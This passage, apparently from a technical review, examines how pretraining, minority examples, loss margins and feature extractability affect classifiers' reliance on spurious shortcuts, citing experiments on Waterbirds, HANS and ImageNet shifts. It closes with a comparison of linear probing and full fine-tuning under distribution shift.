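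Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa for 20 passes through the data, and also trained BERT from random weights. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-Base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-Large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
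| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

On HANS, BERT without pretraining did no better than random guessing (50%), while pretrained models scored higher when they were larger or were pretrained on more text. On PAWS, pretraining made almost no difference, and every model scored below 50%.

The MultiNLI training set contains some examples like those in HANS. In 727 of its pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. Tu and colleagues removed pairs whose second sentence does not follow from the first, starting with those that had the most word overlap. Accuracy on HANS dropped sharply, and after they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were close to random guessing. BERT without pretraining had been close to random guessing from the start. Removing the same number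 of randomly chosen pairs did not lower accuracy. Since 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, the models must have been learning from many partly overlapping pairs as well as from the 727.

BERT without pretraining was trained on all of these examples too but could not use them. Its architecture was the same, so this comparison links better use of minority examples to pretraining, which the Waterbirds removal experiment could not do. Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining does not let a model extrapolate to patterns missing from the fine-tuning data.

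They explained the failure on PAWS in the same way. QQP has only 247 minority examples of the relevant kind, and the pattern is harder to learn. When they fine-tuned models directly on such examples, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS, even with 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, against 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. The number of minority examples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

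Training jointly on related datasets raised BERT-Base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. The jointly trained model scored only 38.2% when 228 of the minority examples were removed from QQP, compared with 44.3% when 228 random examples were removed. So the additional datasets also helped mainly by making the minority examples in QQP more useful.

Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier work that stopped sooner reported 53.8% on HANS for the same model, compared with 62.5% after the longer training. Ghosal and Li saw the same delay on Waterbirds, where average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes and accuracy on minority examples after 50. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off may therefore miss part of the benefit of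 pretraining.

Much larger models are still sensitive to spurious correlations in the fine-tuning data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples carry a spurious correlation. When models were trained on pairs of better and worse answers for one instruction-following task, the higher share lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters from 42.4% to 38.2%, and that of a model with 3 billion parameters from 37.4% to 35.8%. The larger model was more accurate in both cases but lost more accuracy. One task is weak evidence about the effect of model size, and the comparison includes no models without pretraining, so it can't show how much pretraining contributed.

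### Effective robustness

These results are all raw accuracies on minority or otherwise difficult examples. Pretrained networks are also more accurate on ordinary test data, and more accurate networks tend to do better on shifted data, whatever made them more accurate. Effective robustness corrects for this by measuring how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than models trained from scratch that match its accuracy on ordinary data.

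To calculate it, researchers train a set of models from scratch and plot each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. The points often lie close to a straight line after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that stretches the scale near 0% and 100% (Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution). If the fitted line has slope a and intercept b, the effective robustness of a model M is

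ER(M) = Acc_shifted(M) − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(Acc_ordinary(M)) + b)

Suppose a model trained from scratch scores 80% on ordinary data and 60% on shifted data, and a pretrained one scores 90% and 75%. The raw gain on shifted data is 15 points. If the line predicts 74% for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, the effective robustness is only one point.

On Waterbirds, the gap between the two measures can be much larger. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained ResNets from scratch and reached 88.8% accuracy on ordinary data and 32.2% on the worst group. They also trained a generative classifier, which learns what the images of each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new image most probable. The generative classifier reached 96.8% and 79.4%, also without pretraining. Its worst-group accuracy was 47 points higher, yet Li and colleagues found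 that generative classifiers followed the same trend as the ResNets on this dataset, so effective robustness can be near zero even when accuracy on minority groups improves greatly.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue that a single ordinary test set is a poor basis for comparing the effective robustness of models trained on different data, such as ImageNet classifiers and models trained on captioned web images. An ImageNet test set matches the training data of the ImageNet classifiers but not of the others. Fine-tuning every model on the same downstream data makes the comparison fairer, though the pretraining data still differ.

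### In-support and out-of-support shifts

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) used effective robustness to study which failures pretraining can prevent in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. They compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on it. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings of the same categories, some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set of similar photographs, no pretrained model had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

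They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of shift. A shift is in-support if every input in the new setting could reasonably have occurred in the training data. For example, 90% of cats in a training set might appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, with the proportions reversed in the new setting. This shift is in-support because the training set already included some indoor dogs and outdoor cats. A shift is out-of-support if it brings inputs that the training data could not reasonably have contained, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs show daytime.

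By this definition, the usual test on Waterbirds is in-support, because the training set contains all four combinations of bird and background. If bird and background were completely correlated in training, the test would be out-of-support, because the training set would contain no waterbirds on land. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected pretraining to help with out-of-support shifts but not in-support ones.

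### A theorem about the initial weights

They motivated this with a theorem about logistic regression, the linear classifier that DFR also uses, here without a penalty or an offset. Training minimises Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and the sign of w·x gives the predicted label, +1 or −1. Pretraining enters only through the initial weights w_init. The theorem makes two assumptions. The training inputs lie in a subspace W that does not fill the whole space, so some combination of features never varies in training, and the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then converges to

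ŵ = w* + P⊥ w_init

The term w* depends only on the training data and lies in W. The term P⊥ w_init is the part of the initial weights at right angles to W, and therefore to every training input.

The proof follows from the form of a gradient step:

w ← w + η Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

Here η is the step size. Each step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w. This sum always lies in W, so training never changes the part of w perpendicular to W. Inside W the loss is strictly convex, so training reaches the same minimum w* from any starting point. For a new input x that lies in W, the product of P⊥ w_init and x is zero, so the prediction depends only on w*. Pretraining can therefore affect predictions only for inputs that lie at least partly outside W.

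A version of Waterbirds with two features shows what this means for shortcuts. Let the first feature be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the second be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose a few labels are wrong, so that the loss has a minimum. With complete correlation, the only training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and w* gives both features the same weight, c. If the initial weights are (p, q), a waterbird on land, (1, −1), gets the score

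(c − c) + (p − q) = p − q

In this model, when the training set has no minority examples, the contributions of the training data cancel out, so the prediction is right only if pretraining gave the bird more weight than the background. If the training set includes any minority examples, its inputs span both dimensions. No direction is then at right angles to all of them, so the pretrained weights p and q no longer affect the outcome.

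The theorem gives a reason to expect a pattern in fine-tuned networks but does not prove that they follow it, because they do not meet its conditions. Logistic regression works on fixed inputs, whereas pretraining a deep network changes the features its head uses. The loss also has no minimum when a linear model can classify every training example correctly, because larger weights always reduce it further. Nearly all the networks that Ghosal and Li fully fine-tuned on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly. Finally, the theorem assumes that training has found the best solution for the data, but with 56 minority examples a real network may learn the core feature badly.

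### Four artificial shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked for the pattern in real networks by editing ImageNet to make two in-support and two out-of-support shifts. They trained a ViT-B/32 transformer from scratch and used its accuracies at different stages of training to fit the line. They also fully fine-tuned two pretrained versions of the same architecture, CLIP and AugReg.

| Shift | Training images | Shifted test images | Kind | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
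|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | half have a colour tint specific to their class, half a random tint | random tint | in-support | close to zero |
| Label shift | 500 classes are common and 500 rare | the common and rare classes swap places | in-support | close to zero |
| Unseen tint | no added tint | random tint | out-of-support | substantial |
| Flip | upright | upside down | out-of-support | substantial |

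The test images have the same kind of tint in both tint shifts, but pretraining helped only when the tint was new, not when it had been a shortcut in training. The results were similar for different ways of starting the fine-tuning, including fitting the head before training the rest of the network.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut. Effective robustness stayed near zero until 90% of the training images had their class's tint, and then it rose. They suggest that such a dataset is close to out-of-support, since images with a random tint are rare, and that pretrained models may extrapolate better from those few. Tu and colleagues had found something very similar for language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept the parallel, but think that pretraining gives only limited help in such cases and leaves the underlying bias in place.

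The amount of fine-tuning also affected the result. CLIP can start from a head built from text descriptions of the classes, which has not been trained on the tint. With a low learning rate or few passes through the data, the model kept substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint, but it was less accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) had already found that models pretrained on larger datasets show effective robustness during fine-tuning but lose it by convergence. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that longer fine-tuning helps on HANS and Waterbirds, because accuracy on difficult examples can keep rising while effective robustness falls, if models trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy would do just as well on those examples.

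### Natural shifts

Real shifts usually mix familiar and new inputs. To separate them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those of a shifted dataset, and used it to estimate the ratio of each image's probability under ImageNet to its probability under the shifted dataset. They called an image out-of-support if this ratio was below one fifth.

| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
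|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support images. Part of the difference arose because the out-of-support images were harder, which left more accuracy to regain. The difference remained large after Cohen-Wang and colleagues matched the two groups of images for difficulty.

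On ImageNet-V2, there was very little effective robustness on either the in-support or the out-of-support part. The method had labelled four-fifths of that dataset out-of-support, even though the images look much like ImageNet. A classifier can evidently pick up small differences between datasets that are irrelevant to recognising the objects, so "out-of-support" does not always mean that a model has to extrapolate. The in-support results for sketches also rest on only 162 images. More importantly, these datasets have no known shortcut that fails in the in-support part, so they are better evidence that pretraining helps with unfamiliar images than that it does not help with shortcuts.

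Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* that a larger pretraining set does not guarantee robustness after fine-tuning on a downstream dataset.

### How far the findings agree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Ghosal and Li compared a smaller pretraining set with a larger one and reported raw worst-group accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch and subtracted the gain that higher ordinary accuracy predicts. Someone choosing a network for the bird task should prefer the Swin-Base that scored 87.5% to the one that scored 61.7%, whether or not higher ordinary accuracy explains the difference. But the higher score alone does not show that pretraining changed which feature the network relies on most.

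Higher average accuracy does not seem to explain the whole gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k and the middle-sized Swin network pretrained on ImageNet-1k both averaged 93.1%, but their worst-group accuracies were 76.7% and 62.5%, respectively. Among the twelve networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, average and worst-group accuracy were practically uncorrelated. However, this comparison mixes architectures, and even its weaker networks had some pretraining.

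Measuring effective robustness requires a baseline of models trained from scratch, and on Waterbirds those models make a poor baseline. Ghosal and Li's models fitted all the training images but scored 0.1% or less on the worst group, with average accuracies between 54% and 73%. Li and colleagues used a different training recipe, and their ResNets did much better. Still, using either set to predict the worst-group accuracy of a model with 96% average accuracy means extrapolating well beyond the data.

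CelebA allows a more direct comparison, because it is large enough to train a good classifier from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on the whole dataset to recognise blond hair, and it had very little effective robustness in worst-group accuracy over ResNets trained from scratch. Changing the data did produce effective robustness, so they recommend pairing pretraining with a method such as DFR or with a small curated training set. Their result does not contradict the gains on grey hair that Ghosal and Li reported, because those gains were small and in raw accuracy.

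The number of minority examples may explain much of the remaining difference. In the spurious-tint experiment, about 650,000 ImageNet images had a random tint. These give a model trained from scratch many chances to learn the objects without relying on colour, so pretraining adds little. Waterbirds has 240 minority examples and MultiNLI has 727 with complete overlap, too few for an untrained network to learn about birds or grammar. A pretrained network already has most of the relevant features and needs the examples mainly to show that the shortcut sometimes fails. Pretrained models also fail when there are far fewer examples than this, or when the pattern is as difficult as the one in PAWS.

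This account fits the exception at 90% tint and the fourfold reduction in Waterbirds images needed, but it combines experiments with different tasks, networks and measures. Ghosal and Li never varied only the number of minority examples for networks with different amounts of pretraining, and the tint experiment by Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test shortcuts as strong as those in Waterbirds or MultiNLI. A direct test would fine-tune the same architecture from random weights and from weights pretrained on each of several datasets, change only the number of minority examples, and report both raw worst-group accuracy and effective robustness.

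## Why can training still favour the shortcut when better features are available?

Ordinary training tends to find the classifier that fits the training data with the smallest weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, so it can dominate the prediction even when another feature is more reliable. Pretraining can change the outcome by making the core feature stronger relative to the shortcut. Minority examples also push training towards the core feature, but only to the extent that the classifier cannot memorise them.

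### A worked example with two features

Suppose a frozen backbone produces two features, a core feature of size a and a shortcut of size b. Because the backbone is frozen, fine-tuning cannot damage these features. With labels y = ±1, an ordinary example has features x = y·(a, b), and a minority example has x = y·(a, −b). A linear head with weights w gives the score w·x. An example's margin is y w·x, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

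Some set of weights classifies all these examples correctly, so the logistic loss has no minimum. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that it approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

minimise |w|² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example

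The theorem by Cohen-Wang and colleagues excluded this case. In this case, the head's initial weights eventually stop mattering, and pretraining affects the outcome only through the sizes a and b.

Under complete correlation, all the constraints are the same, and the solution is proportional to (a, b). A minority example with label +1 then gets a score proportional to a² − b². With a = 1 and b = 2, the score is 1 − 4 = −3, so the head misclassifies the example. If pretraining raises a to 3, the score is 9 − 4 = 5 and the prediction is correct. In both cases, the larger feature determines the prediction, whether or not it is the core one.

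With one minority example added to the training set, the weights must satisfy both a·w₁ + b·w₂ ≥ 1 and a·w₁ − b·w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives a·w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w = (1/a, 0). A single minority example therefore makes the shortcut's weight zero, however large the shortcut is and however many ordinary examples there are. If this held for real data, the 240 minority examples in Waterbirds would be more than enough to stop the model from using the shortcut.

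### Memorising minority examples

Real images also contain details that occur in only one picture, such as a particular arrangement of branches. Suppose the minority example has a third feature of this kind, with size c = 4, and the ordinary examples have none, to keep the arithmetic simple. With a = 1 and b = 2, the max-margin weights become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The ordinary examples have a margin of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, and the minority example has 1/3 − 2/3 + 4/3 = 1. The squared weights add up to 1/3, compared with 1 for a head that uses only the core feature, so training moves towards the solution that memorises. A new minority example lacks the memorised detail, so its score is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and it is misclassified.

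The table varies the example. The shortcut has size 2 throughout, and each minority example has its own noise feature.

| Core feature size | Minority examples in training | Noise size | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Score of a new minority example (label +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 1/5 | 2/5 | −3/5 |
| 3 | 0 | – | 3/13 | 2/13 | 5/13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
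| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3/11 | 1/11 | 7/11 |

Memorising each example takes some additional weight, so four minority examples are enough for training to favour the core feature over the shortcut, though one is not. When the core feature is stronger, one is enough. This fits the experiments in which pretrained networks made good use of a few dozen or a few hundred minority examples that networks without pretraining could not use.

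*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes the same contrast in a simulated task. When the data had no example-specific features, a model trained in the ordinary way first used the shortcut and later moved its decision boundary to the core feature. When those features were present, the model kept the shortcut and reached zero training loss by memorising the minority examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of memorisation in deep networks to a small portion of neurons.

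A larger classifier can memorise more training examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that increasing model size well beyond the point of zero training error can raise minority-group error while lowering average error. The paper attributes this to the share of minority examples and to how clean the shortcut is compared with the core feature. A classifier that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorise every example in which noise hides the label, whereas one that relies on a clean shortcut has to memorise only the minority examples, which may be far fewer. The paper's Waterbirds experiment used frozen features from a pretrained ResNet-18, so the effect does not require changing the backbone.

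### A perfect core feature can still lose

When the core feature is noisy, the shortcut can help the classifier predict the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed this benefit in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* by using data in which the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training examples and is 10 times as large as the core feature, and the remaining features are random noise. They trained a linear classifier with 300 features on 1,000 examples, and it classified all of them correctly. On new data, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label, but only about 30% of the time when it didn't.

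They also proved that this is not an accident of one simulation. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number of minority examples and d the number of features. The theorem requires a large enough n and, for some constants C₁ and C₂,

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n), B > C₂ √(d/k)

With probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin classifier then depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance. Excess model size makes the problem worse, but it can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples.

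Noise works so well for memorising because, with enough features, the classifier can use it to correct its mistakes on the minority examples while hardly disturbing the others. Suppose the noise weights are a small multiple of the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. For a minority example, its own vector contributes an amount to the classifier's output that grows like d. For any other example, positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the contribution grows only like √d.

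Giving the minority examples more weight in the loss does not help if training runs to convergence, because the constraints of the max-margin problem stay the same. Discarding ordinary examples does change the constraints, as Puli and colleagues point out, but it leaves less data, which increases the risk of overfitting.

### Controlling the margin

If training favours the shortcut because the loss rewards large margins, a different loss should reduce the problem. A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every training example the same margin, whereas one that relies on the shortcut gives ordinary examples larger margins than minority examples. Puli and colleagues proved that, in their linear task with fewer features than examples, a classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples must use only the core feature.

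They tested several losses that discourage very large margins. One of them, which earlier researchers had called spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared score f(x):

log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) + λ f(x)²

This penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments. These are averages over only two runs, and the CelebA baseline varied a lot between them. Puli and colleagues chose the settings for these results using group labels in the validation data, but the gains were still between 7 and 13 points without any group labels. The images and labels stayed the same, so the loss accounts for part of the reliance on shortcuts. But the penalty still left about a fifth of the worst group in Waterbirds misclassified, whereas refitted heads have exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on that dataset.

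### Extractability and evidence in language models

In a language model, the "size" of a feature is harder to define. Researchers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's features with over 90% accuracy, yet a BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI often relies on word overlap instead. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that which of two features a model uses depends on how easily each can be extracted after pretraining, and on how many training examples show that the shortcut can fail.

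They measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to somebody who already has the inputs. To calculate it, they trained a model on growing blocks of data and added up the cost of its errors on each next block. If the model learns the feature quickly and accurately, the total is small. The relative extractability of the core feature is

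MDL(shortcut) / MDL(core)

A value above 1 means the core feature is easier to extract. Two features can both be recovered with high accuracy and still differ greatly on this measure.

Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the core feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, the two features were about equally easy to extract, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the 200,000 training sequences were minority examples. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the core feature's MDL was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when minority examples made up a large share of the data.

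They repeated the test with pretrained models that judged whether sentences were grammatical. In "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", for example, the core feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, "teachers". The shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. For each of 20 such pairs of features, they generated 2,000 training sentences and varied the share of minority examples from 0% to 50%. They then found, for each pair, the smallest share at which the model's F-score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, rose above 0.99 on the test set.

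Models needed fewer minority examples when the core feature was more extractable relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share of minority examples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned to use it even with no minority examples, as the head did in the worked example with a = 3. If the core feature is much harder to extract, a fine-tuned model may never use it, although the same model can learn it when the shortcut is absent.

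These are correlations over 20 pairs of features in artificial sentences, and Lovering and colleagues say they did not establish that extractability causes the model's choice of feature. To test this, an experiment would have to change a feature's extractability before fine-tuning and leave everything else the same.

*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) compared versions of RoBERTa that had received different amounts of pretraining. It fine-tuned them on data in which a grammatical rule and a surface pattern fit the labels equally well. The models learned to represent grammatical features after relatively little pretraining, but came to prefer them over surface features only after much more. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that models fine-tuned by reward, rather than on labelled examples, also favour features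 that are easier to extract.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

For networks in general, one way to define how easily a feature is learned uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs that the kernel only rescales, and its eigenvalue λᵢ is the scaling factor. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training. With squared-error loss and learning rate η, the remaining error along eigenfunction i then shrinks with time t as exp(−η λᵢ t). The network therefore learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

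Lim, Kim and Moon worked out the eigenfunctions for a linear network in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026). They assumed that the data form clusters with the same spread in every direction, and that most of the data are in clusters where the shortcut holds. The directions of these large clusters then have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

The imbalance also remains after training. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another. If cluster k contains a share πₖ of the data and its centre lies at distance mₖ from the origin, the direction of that centre gets a weight of size

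πₖ mₖ / (V + πₖ mₖ²)

where V is the average variance within the clusters. With V = 0.5 and mₖ = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. If V is zero, both get a weight of 1 and the imbalance no longer matters. Variation within groups is thus essential here, as noise was in the max-margin example, although the mechanism is different because squared-error loss does not maximise margins.

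Lim and colleagues conclude that the max-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They proved that under a very strong margin penalty, the decision boundary approaches that of squared-error training, which can still favour the shortcut. This does not contradict the theorem by Puli and colleagues, which assumes a noiseless core feature that a classifier can use alone to give every example the same margin. In the clustered data, every direction is noisy, so no single feature can do that. Photographs are closer to the clustered data, which may be why margin control improved the benchmark results without removing the reliance on shortcuts.

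### Dogs, cats and the effect of pretraining

To apply the idea to real networks, Lim and colleagues defined the availability of a labelling as its alignment with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. If g is the list of labels (+1 or −1) for a sample of images and K the matrix of kernel values between them, availability is

gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. They compared the true labels with a "shortcut labelling", which they built from the mistakes a trained network makes. For cats and dogs, it counts only dark cats as cats.

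In the training set for this test, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. Lim and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and another from ImageNet weights. In the network without pretraining, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true one both early and late in training, and the test predictions followed the shortcut. In the pretrained network, the true labels had higher availability throughout, and the test predictions followed them more closely. The downstream data were the same, so pretraining had changed which labelling was easier to learn.

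ImageNet contains many labelled images of dogs and cats, so this is a favourable case for pretraining. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 also had higher average availability for the shortcut labelling on Waterbirds and CelebA, but that evidence is weaker. On Waterbirds with the usual cross-entropy loss, the difference was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.045 across runs. The shortcut labelling also came from the network's own predictions, so some agreement between the labelling and the network is unsurprising.

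*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, under a simplified model of the data, a network learns the shortcut faster early in training if the shortcut is both common in the data and stronger than the core feature.

### Competition during training

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof accounts for how real networks build new features as they train, which kernel theory with a constant kernel leaves out. The proof covers the XOR task, where the label depends on whether two entries of the input agree, and a third entry is the shortcut. They assumed small random initial weights, a fresh batch of data at every step, and a share λ of minority examples that shrinks faster than 1/log(d), where d is the length of the input.

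At first, the weights on both features grow by a similar factor at each step. But the shortcut also receives a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, because neither of the two core entries predicts the label on its own. Once the shortcut classifies most examples with a margin γ, those examples hardly contribute to the gradient, and the growth of the core feature slows to about exp(−γ) times its earlier rate.

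With a constant share of minority examples, the shortcut stops growing before this suppression is complete. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified version with a single neuron. The shortcut levels off at a margin of γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ), and the core feature then grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*

The rate falls from about 0.28 with 5% minority examples to about 0.09 with 1%, so the core feature takes roughly three times as long to catch up. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters* that networks trained on similar artificial tasks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut held in 99% of examples, provided they received unlimited new data. With a limited dataset, slower learning of the core feature led to worse accuracy. The delay was longer when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label.

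The analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar starts from random weights, but it suggests how pretraining could help. In the simplified version, the core feature overtakes the shortcut after a time of

log(√γ* / s) / R

where s is the initial strength of the core feature and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With 5% minority examples, raising s from 0.01 to 0.1 shortens this time from about 18 to about 10. A pretrained network that already represents the core feature would have such a head start, though it may have one for the shortcut as well.

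## Is it more robust to freeze the pretrained features or to fine-tune them?

Whether freezing or fine-tuning is more robust depends on how the new data differ from the training data. When the type of image changes, for instance from photographs to drawings, freezing a good pretrained backbone usually gives higher accuracy than full fine-tuning. When the images stay similar but a shortcut no longer predicts the label, full fine-tuning has done better, at least on Waterbirds. In these comparisons, the head was fitted to the ordinary downstream data, including any shortcut, whereas DFR fits it to balanced data.

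### Ten distribution shifts

The best-known evidence for freezing comes from Kumar and colleagues, who compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts in 2022. They used a CLIP transformer for the four ImageNet shifts and ResNet-50 networks for the others, some of them pretrained without labels with MoCo-v2. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
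|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, photographs of the same objects from another source | 82.4% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of the CIFAR-10 test set | 92.3% | 82.7% |
| Entity-30 | other subtypes of the same 30 categories | 60.7% | 63.2% |
| Living-17 | other subtypes of the same 17 animals | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| DomainNet sketches | photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% |
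| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a close imitation of the ImageNet test set | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R, paintings, sculptures and cartoons | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A, photographs that an earlier ResNet-50 found difficult | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| Average | | 59.3% | 66.2% |

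On ordinary test data, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%, but on shifted data fine-tuning was about 7 points worse. It was more accurate than linear probing on only two of the shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose test images closely resemble the training images.

Most of the average difference comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven shifts, linear probing led by only about one point on average. DomainNet is also unusual because linear probing did better on ordinary sketches too (89.4% against 84.5%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that its roughly 20,000 training images may be too few for fine-tuning to work well.

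Freezing is a good choice only if the pretrained features are already good enough for the task. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison with MoCo-v1, an older version of the pretraining method whose features are about 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then reached 71% accuracy on the shifted images, while linear probing reached only 66%.

### Feature distortion

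Kumar and colleagues explain the loss on shifted data with a model in which both the backbone and the head are linear, f(x) = vᵀBx. Fine-tuning minimises the squared error

L = Σ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and the gradient with respect to the backbone weights is

∇_B L = 2 Σ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

Let u be a direction at right angles to every training input. Then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, so (∇_B L)u = 0, and training never changes Bu, the features that the backbone computes for u. Training does change the features of the training inputs, and the head adapts to those changes. When a new input has a component along u, the model applies the adapted head to the old features for that component. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

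They illustrate this with an example that has two input dimensions and one feature. Suppose the correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, the pretrained feature is 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the head is one number v, which starts at zero. In all the training data, x₂ = 0. The pretrained feature is perfect, since multiplying it by 20/3 gives the right output everywhere. Linear probing finds v = 20/3 from the training data, so it is also right when x₂ is not zero.

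Full fine-tuning changes v and the feature's first weight, b₁, while the second weight stays at 3. Each of the two changes at a rate proportional to the other, so with very small steps v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −9. Training stops when v·b₁ = 20, which happens at v = 4 and b₁ = 5. The model now computes

4(5x₁ + 3x₂) = 20x₁ + 12x₂

It is right on all the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 12 instead of 20. Stopping early would not help, because the output for this input is 3v, which rises only from 0 to 12 during training.

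The general theorem, which covers many dimensions and features, assumes that the shifted data have components in some directions of the input space where the training inputs have none. As the pretrained features approach perfect ones, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's error at every point during training. On unshifted data, fine-tuning does better whenever the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the training data.

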